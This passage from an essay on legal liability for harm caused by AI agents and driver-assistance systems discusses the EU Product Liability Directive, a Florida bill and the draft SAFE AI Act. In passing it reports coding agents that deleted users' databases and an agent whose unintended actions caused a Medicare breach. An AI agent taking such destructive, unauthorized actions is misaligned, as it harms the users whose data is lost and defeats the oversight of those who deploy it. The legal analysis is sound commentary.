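The law leaves open who pays, because defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Suppose one of the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS had sued in California over its lost data. Neither Crane's company nor the maker of the coding agent could have avoided liability by saying that the agent chose to delete the database. But each could have blamed the other, and a jury would have had to compare what they controlled. The law therefore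 stops people from blaming the machine's choices, but it still lets the supervisor and the maker blame each other. It also leaves a true responsibility gap open, since a victim who must prove negligence still loses if nobody was negligent.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps victims more. It covers products first sold after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If an AI system is too complex for a victim to explain how it caused the harm, the court must presume the link once the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. Htin slightly overstates the rule by leaving out what the victim must still show.

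Under the directive, a maker also can't reduce what it owes an injured person because a third party, such as a supervisor, contributed to the harm. If a European court found that a defect and a distracted driver had together caused a crash like the one in Key Largo, the maker would owe the bystanders their full compensation, not 33% of it. The maker could then try to recover some of the money from the driver. If the driver herself were injured, her carelessness could reduce or eliminate her award.

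This makes the maker, instead of the victim, bear the risk that a driver can't pay. That is sensible, since the bystander controlled nothing. But the directive would do little for most of the users whose agents deleted their data, because it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

### Bills that pull in opposite directions

The United States has no federal law on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. Greenberg Traurig's *Self Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* notes that if a Level 3 car signals for a takeover too late, or the person fails to respond, both the maker and the "driver" may be liable. Legislators have proposed very different rules for such cases.

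In Florida, Senator Tom Leek introduced Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems and restricted when courts could award punitive damages. The bill stalled in the Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, but Leek could introduce it again, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a report by Electrek. One of Tesla's lobbying firms in the state capital had recently begun to work on this issue specifically.

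Such a limit would protect makers from unpredictable juries, which might encourage them to sell systems that save lives. But Tesla decided where McGee could use Autosteer and how soon he could turn it back on after a strikeout. Reducing Tesla's liability would give it less reason to get those decisions right, without giving drivers any more control.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, takes the opposite approach. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the Act would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. The Medicare breach is the clearest example of what the Act seems to target, since OpenAI built and ran the agent and said it had not intended the agent's actions.

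The rule would be harder to apply when a customer runs the agent. A developer could argue that an action was intended because the customer asked for it or approved it. Approval prompts would then become evidence, and a single click might shift liability from the developer to a user who had clicked "yes" 200 times that day. Congress could prevent this by requiring the developer to show that the user understood what she was approving.
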